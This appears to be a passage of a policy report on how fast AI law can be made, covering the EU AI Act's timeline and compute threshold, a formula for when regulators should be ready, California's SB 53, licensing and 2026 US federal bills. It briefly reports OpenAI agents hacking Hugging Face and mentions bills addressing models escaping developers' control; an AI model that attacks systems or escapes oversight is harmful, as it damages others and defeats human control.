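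## The EU AI Act: how long a law takes while the technology changes

The European Union's AI Act is a good case for measuring how long a law takes, because it is the world's first comprehensive AI law and the EU has published the date of each step. The European Commission drafts EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, then amend the draft and must agree on a single text.

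### From proposal to binding rules

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI by intended use, banning a few uses and imposing heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants. Before selling software for a high-risk use, a company would have to set up a system for managing risks, meet data standards and assess its own compliance. The draft imposed no duties on most other uses.

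This approach suits products with one purpose. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants knows what its customers will do with it. ChatGPT has no particular purpose, but a recruiter can use it for the same task by pasting in CVs and asking for the best five. Tekla Emborg's Verfassungsblog article *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that the 2021 draft did not define general-purpose AI, the Act's term for what this report calls foundation models.

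GPT-3 had already been out for most of a year, so the Commission could have known that such models existed. But it lacked a reason to think they would matter soon, and forecasters would not have given it one. In the contest on MATH and MMLU a few months later, forecasters expected the best model to solve about half of the MATH problems in 2025.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council settled its position on the draft. During 2023 Parliament and the Council worked out a chapter on general-purpose models and were still arguing over it in the last weeks of negotiations. They reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks.

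The table combines dates from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with scores from earlier in this report. The time horizons are METR's, at 50% reliability. The table counts only completed months.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal | Months since last step | Best models at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | 0 | | 6.9% on MATH |
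| December 2022 | Council's position | 19 | 19 | 50.3% on MATH |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | 31 | 12 | at least 69.6% on MATH |
| August 2024 | Entry into force | 39 | 8 | about 95% on MATH a month later |
| February 2025 | First bans apply | 45 | 6 | 94.8% on MATH |
| August 2025 | Rules for models apply | 51 | 6 | time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce the rules for models | 63 | 12 | time horizon of about 12 hours or more |
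| December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk uses apply | 79 | 16 | |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside other products apply | 87 | 8 | |

The regulatory lead time was therefore 45 months for the bans and 51 months for the rules on models. Counting from October 2020, when EU leaders asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI, would add about six months to each. Models had nearly saturated the MATH benchmark before any part of the Act applied. At METR's long-run pace, time horizons grow about 250-fold in 51 months.

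The figure of 51 months somewhat overstates how long the rules for models took, because nobody had written them in April 2021. Counting from the release of ChatGPT, they took 32 months to apply and 44 months to become enforceable. The high-risk rules were in the draft from the start and will take 79 or 87 months from April 2021 to apply. The rules for models therefore took effect first despite being added later, and the slower high-risk rules have the least to do with recent advances in AI.

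### How the Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules

Under the original Act, most high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI inside products such as medical devices a year later. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying both in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament adopted the AI part on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original August deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

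That took eight months, compared with 39 for the original Act, which shows that the EU can amend a law much faster than it can write one. But the Omnibus mostly changed dates in an existing law, and everyone involved faced a fixed deadline, so the comparison doesn't prove that the EU could write another AI Act that quickly.

One of the main reasons for the delay, which had little to do with what models could do, was a lack of harmonised standards. These are technical documents that turn a general duty, such as making a system robust, into something an engineer can test. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies for the documents in May 2023, and that they missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline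 of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still unfinished.

The first standard therefore took about 41 months from the Commission's request, slightly longer than the Act took to go from proposal to law. Even if Parliament and the Council had agreed on the text in a week, companies would still have had to wait for standards. National governments were late too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that several member states had yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise certain AI systems. Estimates of lead time based only on the legislative stages leave out a large part of it.

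The Omnibus postponed most high-risk rules by 16 months. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, as METR has recently measured, models will handle tasks 16 times as long by the end of the delay, or about six times as long at the slower long-run pace. This probably matters less for software that ranks job applicants than for an agent that acts on its own, but the high-risk rules will cover some agents too.

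### What the EU enforces in December 2026

| Rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Eight bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work | Applied since February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | Applied since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Applied since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
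| Transparency rules, such as marking AI-generated content | Applied since August 2026, with extra time until 2 December for some older systems |
| Most high-risk uses | Due in December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside other products | Due in August 2028 |

The high-risk rules, which make up much of the Act, don't apply yet, so a Commission spokesman was exaggerating when he told reporters in September that the Act "is fully enforced" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

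The rules for models also leave a long gap between the release of some models and their compliance deadline. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), developers have until August 2027 to comply for models put on the market before August 2025. GPT-4, one of the models legislators had in mind, came out in March 2023, in the middle of the negotiations. Its deadline is more than four years after its release, when few people are likely to be using it. GPT-5 came out within a week after the rules began to apply in August 2025, so its developer had no such grace period.

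The European Commission can demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks with developers as the Commission's first choice, with these powers in reserve.

So far the AI Office has mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it also asked whether new models are becoming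 harder to monitor.

### The 10^25 threshold

The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. A model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Because these are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication).

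By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. PaLM, the model that Google turned into Minerva, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 780 billion tokens. That comes to 6 × (5.4 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^11), or about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the threshold. The further training that produced Minerva added only a few per cent, so despite its result on MATH, Minerva would have been exempt from the extra duties unless the Commission had designated it individually.

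*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why regulators liked this measure. For several years, the surest way to make a better model was to train it with more computing power and data, and researchers could roughly predict the improvement. Large training runs also need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which a government can track. Because only a few rich companies can afford such runs, a high threshold keeps the burden off small firms.

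The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the legal text, does not explain why the threshold is 10^25 rather than 10^24 or 10^26. The threshold fell between the compute used to train PaLM in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, so it singled out the most advanced models of the year legislators agreed on it.

### Reasoning models and cheaper training

More computing power can now improve a model's abilities after training as well as during it. A reasoning model such as o1 does better on hard problems when it has longer to work on them, and none of that computation is training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, and then lets it spend a hundred times as long on each answer. The model may be able to do much more, but its training total stays the same.

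Majority voting had already improved Minerva's performance without further training, so the amount of training did not fully determine a model's ability even before the EU chose its threshold. Reasoning models made the relationship between training and ability much weaker.

Some of the extra work may still count toward the threshold, because developers also have to train a model to reason, and the law counts the "cumulative" computation used for training. But Caputo thinks regulators would have to stretch that phrase quite far to capture the real source of the new abilities. The largest reasoning models would probably pass 10^25 anyway, so the problem is mainly with smaller ones.

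A fixed threshold would have become outdated even without reasoning models. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a sixth each year. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of 216 (6³) in the three years since the political agreement. An ability that took 10^25 operations to produce in December 2023 would now take about 5 × 10^22, far below the threshold. The estimate is very uncertain, but even if the computation needed only halved each year, it would have fallen to an eighth over the same period.

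Meanwhile, developers use more computing power every year, so more of their models exceed the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. The threshold now excludes small models that are as capable as the best models of 2023, while including large ones that are no longer among the most capable.

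Changing the threshold can fix only one of these faults, and makes the other worse. The EU should raise it if the aim is to watch the few most advanced models, and lower it if the aim is to catch every model as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2023. Article 51 doesn't settle which to do. It requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the "state of the art", which suggests raising it, but it also mentions better algorithms as a reason for a change, which suggests lowering it.

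### An update power that the Commission hasn't used

The Commission can change the threshold itself, without a new law, by adopting a delegated act. Parliament and the Council can block the act but don't have to negotiate its text. The Commission also has a duty to make such changes, because under Article 51 it "shall" amend the threshold when necessary.

The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold, which was still 10^25 in the legal text of 27 July 2026, after the Omnibus. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note from February that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April, according to Bertuzzi, experts and national governments had called for an update, but the Commission still hadn't committed to one.

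Caution about changing the threshold is understandable when developers have planned around it. But the Commission has not changed it in the three years since the political agreement, though it could do so on its own initiative. In 2023, Emborg recommended delegated acts as a way for EU law to keep up with AI, mainly for the list of high-risk uses. The record on the threshold suggests that a quick procedure is not enough if officials can't decide whether to raise or lower it.

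The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. This could cover a small but dangerous reasoning model, provided someone notices it. Caputo doubts that regulators can examine every general-purpose model, and expects the threshold to decide most cases in practice. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and can't test very many models.

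### Was the law too slow or too early?

Critics have drawn opposite conclusions from this history. Emborg concludes that the law was too slow. Her article discusses the "pacing problem", legal scholar Gary Marchant's 2011 term for technology advancing faster than the law. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which is little time for a legislature to act, while Facebook took four and a half years.

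This side can now also cite events from 2026. In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The rules for models had applied for almost a year by then, but the Commission could not enforce them until days later. In November, three campaign groups and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the latest models had acquired dangerous abilities to carry out cyberattacks. They also complained that the strictest duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and called for the Commission to use all its powers, including fines.

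The EU was not slow compared with other governments, though. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and permission for companies to coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had put much of this into law a year earlier.

One argument that the EU acted too early is that it repeatedly wrote rules for technology that was about to change. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, written in mid-2025, argues that this happened twice. The Commission first wrote rules for AI systems with particular uses, just before general-purpose models became dominant. Legislators then added a training threshold and duties that apply before release, just before developers turned to reasoning models and frequent small updates. Caputo similarly criticizes the Act's wording because it regulates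 "models", while agents, which combine a model with tools and instructions, may now be the greater source of risk.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects more to how much the Act requires than to its timing. Raposo thinks that the requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the Omnibus only delayed them. If so, companies will face the same excessive requirements in December 2027 as they would have in August 2026.

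Leicht's argument is strong on the threshold but weaker on the high-risk rules. An employer that rejects applicants unfairly does the same harm whether the software is a simple formula or the latest language model, so a rule about hiring doesn't become obsolete when the technology changes. The high-risk rules are late mainly because the standards are late. Leicht also concedes that a government that waits may not know that a new kind of AI deserves a law until it is too late to write one.

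If the Commission had waited for ChatGPT before it began, and the rules for models had then taken the same 51 months, they would have applied from about March 2027 instead of August 2025. By this rough estimate, legislators saved about 19 months because they could add the new chapter to an existing draft. The estimate assumes that a fresh law would have moved at the same speed, but the alarm over ChatGPT might have made it faster.

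But a faster process would not always have been better. If the EU had finished the Act in 18 months, it would have become law in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and would have included little or nothing about general-purpose models.

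## How early regulators should prepare, and in what form

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took 51 months to go from proposal to binding law. A regulator working at that pace has to pick a target date years before it knows when a capability will arrive. Aiming for the median forecast makes sense only if being a year late is no worse than being a year early.

### Choosing the date to be ready

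Let a be the loss from each year of being ready too early, mostly in compliance work and delayed products, and b the loss from each year of being ready too late, in harm that the rule would have prevented. Let r be the date regulators are ready, and F(r) the probability that the capability has arrived by then.

Now suppose the regulator postpones r by one day. With probability 1 − F(r) the capability still hasn't arrived, and the postponement saves a day's worth of a. With probability F(r) it has arrived, and the postponement adds a day's worth of b. Postponing is worthwhile as long as a × (1 − F(r)) is greater than b × F(r). F(r) rises as r gets later, so the two eventually become equal, and the expected cost is lowest at that point:

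F(r) = a/(a + b)

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, because a newspaper seller must weigh unsold copies against missed sales in the same way. If a and b are equal, the formula gives 1/2, which is the median. If being late is four times as bad as being early, it gives 1/5, so the regulator should be ready by the 20th percentile of the forecast.

Suppose that in January 2024 forecasters put the 20th percentile for the arrival of some dangerous capability at January 2029 and the median at January 2032, and that a rule takes 52 months to make. A regulator that wants the rule ready by the 20th percentile date would have to start work in September 2024. If it aimed for the median instead, it could wait until September 2027, but it would have an even chance of being late.

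Nobody knows a and b precisely, but the target doesn't depend on them very strongly. If lateness is three times as harmful as earliness, the target is the 25th percentile, and if it is nine times as harmful, the target is the 10th. The median is too late in both cases.

The formula treats every year of lateness as equally bad, although a capability might do most of its harm in the first few months, before anyone has adapted to it. It also assumes that a rule written now would be as good as one written in five years, which critics of early regulation reject.

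### If the forecasts run late

F(r) should be the true probability that the capability has arrived, but regulators only have the forecasters' estimate of it. If capabilities tend to arrive sooner than forecasters expect, their 20th percentile is too late a target. The table shows how this changes the invented example, assuming that forecast waiting times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates.

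| Capabilities arrive in | Corrected ready date | Start of work | Chance of arriving before the forecasters' 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast time | January 2029 | September 2024 | 20% |
| Three-quarters of the forecast time | October 2027 | June 2023 | 37% |
| Half the forecast time | July 2026 | March 2022 | 66% |

Both corrected start dates are earlier than January 2024, when the regulator received the forecast, so it should start at once. It will still miss its target, because 52 months of work takes it to May 2028. The exact size of the correction doesn't affect when the regulator should begin, but it does affect how much it should spend on finishing sooner or on temporary measures.

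A few misses can't establish how much earlier than forecast capabilities tend to arrive. Suppose three capabilities have all arrived before the forecasters' 20th percentile, and regulators want to know whether capabilities arrive in half the forecast time or three-quarters of it. If the three arrivals were independent, they would be between five and six times as likely under the first possibility as under the second. But if a single cause, such as unexpectedly high spending on training, produced all three, they count as one miss, and the ratio is less than two.

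The real errors also vary too much for a single correction to fit them. Progress on MATH came almost three years earlier than forecast, and the LEAP panel's forecast for a Millennium problem was about 11 years too late. But AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred, and the 2019 list of Metaculus questions showed no overall bias. A regulator that made every forecast date earlier by the same number of years would be basing its correction on the most famous failures.

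It makes more sense to give some weight to several corrections at once. In the example, a regulator might think it equally likely that the forecast needs no correction and that capabilities will arrive in half the forecast time. The 20th percentile of the combined forecast is then about March 2027, seven months earlier than the midpoint between the two ready dates, because the faster scenario accounts for most of the probability in the early years. Uncertainty about the correction is therefore a reason to be ready somewhat earlier, as long as being late does more harm than being early.

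The target also depends on what the regulator is preparing, because *a* varies so much. If each year without a team of testers once they are needed would be 19 times as bad as each year of employing them too early, the formula gives the 5th percentile, which is also about March 2027 on the uncorrected forecast. If having a strict licensing system a year too early would be as bad as having it a year too late, the target is the median, January 2032. The same forecast can therefore justify having the testers almost five years before the licences.

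### Rules that wait for a test result

With a capability trigger, legislators write duties in advance that take effect only when a model passes a stated test, whatever the date. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, calls a similar idea "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper of that name. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that users couldn't easily get such help from it. A dormant rule costs companies little, so a regulator risks little by finishing it early.

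A regulator that uses a trigger doesn't need to forecast a date, but it still has to forecast how fast capabilities will improve. Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, and a developer needs eight months to build safeguards. If time horizons double every four months, the trigger has to be at 10 hours, two doublings below the danger level. At METR's long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days, a trigger at 17 hours would be low enough. If the regulator chose 17 hours but progress followed the faster pace, models would reach 40 hours about five months later, and the safeguards would be three months late. That is still much better than relying on some of the date forecasts, which would have left regulators years late.

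The tests are a bigger weakness. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody could have enforced a 17-hour trigger then. A 10-hour trigger would have been little better, because the margin of error around Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate was so wide that its developer could reasonably have argued in court that the model was below the trigger.

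The regulator also needs harder tests ready for when the first ones become too easy, and someone has to run them all in time. If testers check the leading models every six months and horizons double every four months, a model's horizon can reach almost three times the trigger before anyone notices. SecureBio took about a year to discover that a released Google model could beat the median virologist on SecureBio's test. Because developers can raise a released model's scores by building better tools around it, a trigger has to specify the tools as well as the test.

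A written test may measure the wrong thing. The trial with 153 beginners found no clear benefit from using models that had outscored most virologists on a written test. A trigger based on such a test will sometimes impose expensive duties when the practical danger is still small. A regulator may prefer that to waiting for trial results, but it should count the expense as a cost of the policy.

### Making companies report

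California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, mostly requires companies to disclose information. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. These include the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage.

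Under SB 53, a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report on it. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or inform the authorities within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not give officials the power to block a model for being too dangerous.

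Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect within a year. He had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but the governor vetoed it that September. Even counting from February 2024, California had a frontier AI law in effect in less than two years, compared with 51 months for the EU's rules on models. SB 53 was easier to write because companies set their own safety thresholds, so legislators didn't have to agree on any.

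A reporting law needs very little forecasting. Legislators have to predict roughly which companies will be at the frontier, but not what the models will be able to do or when. The 10^26 threshold will still go out of date for the same reasons as the EU's 10^25 threshold, and it would miss a dangerous model trained with less compute.

The law's flexibility can also make it fail. A company can publish a vague plan and follow it faithfully. It cannot report incidents it hasn't noticed, and it may consider the most useful evidence too sensitive to publish, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment. Reports are also of little use if nobody in government has the time or training to read them. But a regulator that has received two years of incident reports is much better prepared to write the next law than one that has only read about incidents in the news.

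### Building the regulator first

Some of the slowest parts of regulation are hiring people who understand the models, finding secure ways to handle companies' secrets, and giving an agency the legal power to act. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argue that governments should do this work immediately and avoid heavy regulation for now.

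Their argument starts from four assumptions. There is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. A technology that matters this much to national security will inevitably need some government oversight. Building the institutions will take years, so a government can't wait until the technology exists to start.

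Among other measures, the essay recommends ways for governments to collect information from companies, protection for whistleblowers, information sharing between allies and the capacity to test models before release. It also recommends legal definitions that an agency can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Winter and Bullock expect these measures to place a negligible burden on companies and taxpayers to bear the cost.

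This approach can work even if forecasts are very poor. A government needs only to accept that transformative AI within ten years is a real possibility, as many people with late median forecasts do. The AI Impacts respondents, for example, gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

The claim that the burdens are negligible is less convincing. The list includes mandatory government testing, which could delay releases, and a week's delay matters to a company whose competitors release models every few weeks. The essay also argues that if governments take the possibility seriously, almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth doing. That argument weakens the case for the lighter measures, because it would justify far more than hiring and reporting, including some of the heavy regulation its authors want to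 avoid.

Regulators can also leave their capacity unused. The European Commission, for example, has so far not used its power to update its training threshold. Conversely, a government can use broad powers against companies it dislikes, so regulatory powers must be created with limits, such as court review and expiry dates.

### Licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, gives three reasons why the most advanced models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop a released model from being misused, and models can spread widely through open release or theft. It proposes that expert bodies set safety standards and that companies register with the government and report to it. It discusses licensing as one way to enforce the standards, and compares this to licensing in aviation, power generation,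 drug manufacturing and banking.

Under a licensing system, a developer would have to show a regulator that its model is safe enough before releasing it, and perhaps before training it. The government would not have to show that the model is unsafe. This is a large advantage over the other approaches for capabilities that could cause irreversible harm, because reports arrive after an incident and triggers can respond too slowly.

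Licensing also relies the most on forecasts. The regulator has to know which dangers to test for and what counts as safe enough, and it needs staff and tests in place before the first application. *Certified Safe* argued that the preparatory work has to start early for this reason. If the standards are late, officials can either refuse all applications or approve models they can't judge. The EU's high-risk rules have run into a version of this problem, and legislators postponed them.

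Delay would be another problem. METR's time horizons have recently doubled in less than six months, so a model held for a six-month review could be well behind unlicensed models from other countries by the time it came out. Large companies can withstand such delays more easily than small ones and have more opportunity to influence the standards. Several of the paper's authors worked at leading AI companies. A regulator should be wary of standards that happen to match what those companies already do, though the authors' affiliations aren't a reason to reject the proposal.

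### Laws that expire or change

A law will become outdated, and a review clause sets a time to correct it. The strongest kind is a sunset clause, under which a provision lapses unless legislators renew it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a US example from June, a draft that would have overridden certain state AI laws for only three years.

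To choose the interval between reviews, regulators need to forecast how quickly the rule will become outdated. Over three years, time horizons would grow about 50-fold at METR's long-run pace, and about 500-fold if they doubled every four months. At either pace, a duty based on what models can do today could be irrelevant by the first review, while a duty to report incidents would probably stay relevant much longer.

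When nobody acts on a review clause, the law's default decides what happens. Under a sunset clause, even a provision that works well lapses if the legislature deadlocks. If the law only gives an agency the power to update a rule, the old rule stays in force until the agency acts, as has happened with the EU's threshold. A sunset clause is therefore better for provisions that would do more harm by staying than by lapsing. A federal override of state laws is a good candidate, because the states could legislate again if Congress did nothing.

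### The case for waiting

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument against hurrying in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and the much slower process of people and organisations coming to rely on those products. Most of AI's effects, good and bad, depend on this last stage. For example, a model that can diagnose a disease affects patients only once hospitals use it.

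Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to take decades. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came only after they rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers around many small motors. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a program meant to warn American hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who checked it at one hospital found that it missed two-thirds of the cases, so hospitals have good reason to be slow to trust the next such program.

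If they are right, regulators have been looking at the wrong dates, because what matters for a rule is when people start using a capability widely enough for it to do harm. Forecasts for the MATH benchmark may have been years too late, but nobody needed a law when a model passed 50% on its competition problems. The history of radiology also supports their view, because AI became good at reading images long before it could replace a radiologist.

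Bad laws are also hard to remove. In 1986 Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which allowed the authorities to obtain emails without a search warrant once they had been on a server for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive and people usually downloaded their mail, so a message left for six months looked abandoned. Within two decades, ordinary people were keeping years of private mail online. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the Senate never passed the bill.

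Congress had in effect written a technology forecast into law, and the forecast stayed there after it was widely known to be wrong. The timing formula includes the burden of regulating early only until the capability arrives, but a badly designed rule can do damage for decades afterwards and may even block a better one. Legislators also know less about what a rule will have to deal with when they write it earlier.

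The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. The biology trial, for example, took over a year, and companies had replaced the models it tested before the results came out.

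### What waiting would cost

The argument from slow adoption is strong for some harms and weak for others. A hospital needs approval, training and insurance before it can rely on a model, but a criminal needs only an account or a downloaded copy. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't depend on widespread adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders can use AI too, and that society should focus on withstanding attacks. That advice is sensible for cyberattacks but less reassuring for an epidemic. It also takes years to carry out, so it gives regulators little reason to delay.

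Suppose the regulator in the earlier example starts only when the capability arrives, and then needs 52 months. If being late is four times as harmful as being early by the same amount of time, that delay does as much harm as having the rule ready 17 years too soon. For a government that could act within 12 months, the delay would do only as much harm as being four years early. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for governments that can legislate quickly. California has shown that a reporting law can be passed quickly, but there is less reason to think anyone could write technical standards that fast.

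The email law is also a better argument against some early rules than against early preparation. Its fault was that it set a number based on a guess about how people would use a technology, and only Congress could change that number. A statute with a fixed training threshold carries the same risk. Hiring testers and collecting incident reports avoid that risk because a government can redirect the testers and change the reporting forms.

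These measures also make the evidence dilemma less severe. Waiting alone produces evidence about risks only when something goes wrong, so someone has to run trials, record incidents and give independent researchers access to the models. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty by funding research and monitoring how AI is used and how it fails. They disagree sharply with Winter and Bullock about how fast AI will change society, but both pairs would have a government do many of the same things this year. On policy, they disagree mainly over licences and other rules that restrict models before they have caused harm.

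### US federal bills in December 2026

Congress has debated most of these approaches in 2026, but it has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. That draft came out shortly after Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill and the White House issued an executive order on AI security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by September.

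The bill combines reporting, licensing and emergency powers. The duties increase with a company's size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
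| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Allow continuous assessment by a licensed outside evaluator |

The government would license the evaluators but not the models. An evaluator would judge whether a company had reduced its catastrophic risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick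 hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

This emergency power works somewhat like a capability trigger, but it relies on an official's judgement instead of a test score. That avoids the problem of saturated tests, but it gives developers no notice, because the power applies only once a catastrophe is possible. The safety plans and evaluators would have to provide the earlier warning.

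The bill would let officials raise the 10^26 threshold by rule, but its summary mentions no power to lower it. Raising it would keep the law focused on the few most advanced developers. But as algorithms improve, a model trained with less compute than the threshold could become as dangerous as the ones that worry Congress today, and it would be exempt from the whole law, including the emergency orders.

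The Senate has made less progress. In September, negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senators also had separate proposals, including John Kennedy's for an AI "kill switch" and Bernie Sanders' for a ban on superintelligence. None of them had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

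Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) also reports that the draft would let AI companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June.

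The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill define catastrophe similarly but differ over who has to act first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can stop a model and the courts review the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model, and the court would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would also have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving it in use.

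Anthropic has some reason to want a court involved. Hashim, who is very critical of the draft, describes it as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. But the FRONTIER Act already has court review and short expiry dates to guard against that. Having to win a court case before acting is a serious handicap when the danger is, by definition, imminent.

The draft's rigidity is harder to defend. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and states could no longer fill the gap with their own frontier laws, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. This is an odd choice for a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, thinks AI might be fully able to improve itself as early as 2027. But Hashim thinks the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research are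 better than the FRONTIER Act's.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised changes after safety advocates attacked the draft. The company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

Democrats won back Congress in November and take control in January. Their senators were already debating how to pass AI safeguards quickly, and one proposed a special committee for the purpose, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). But bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. To become law, any bill will also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

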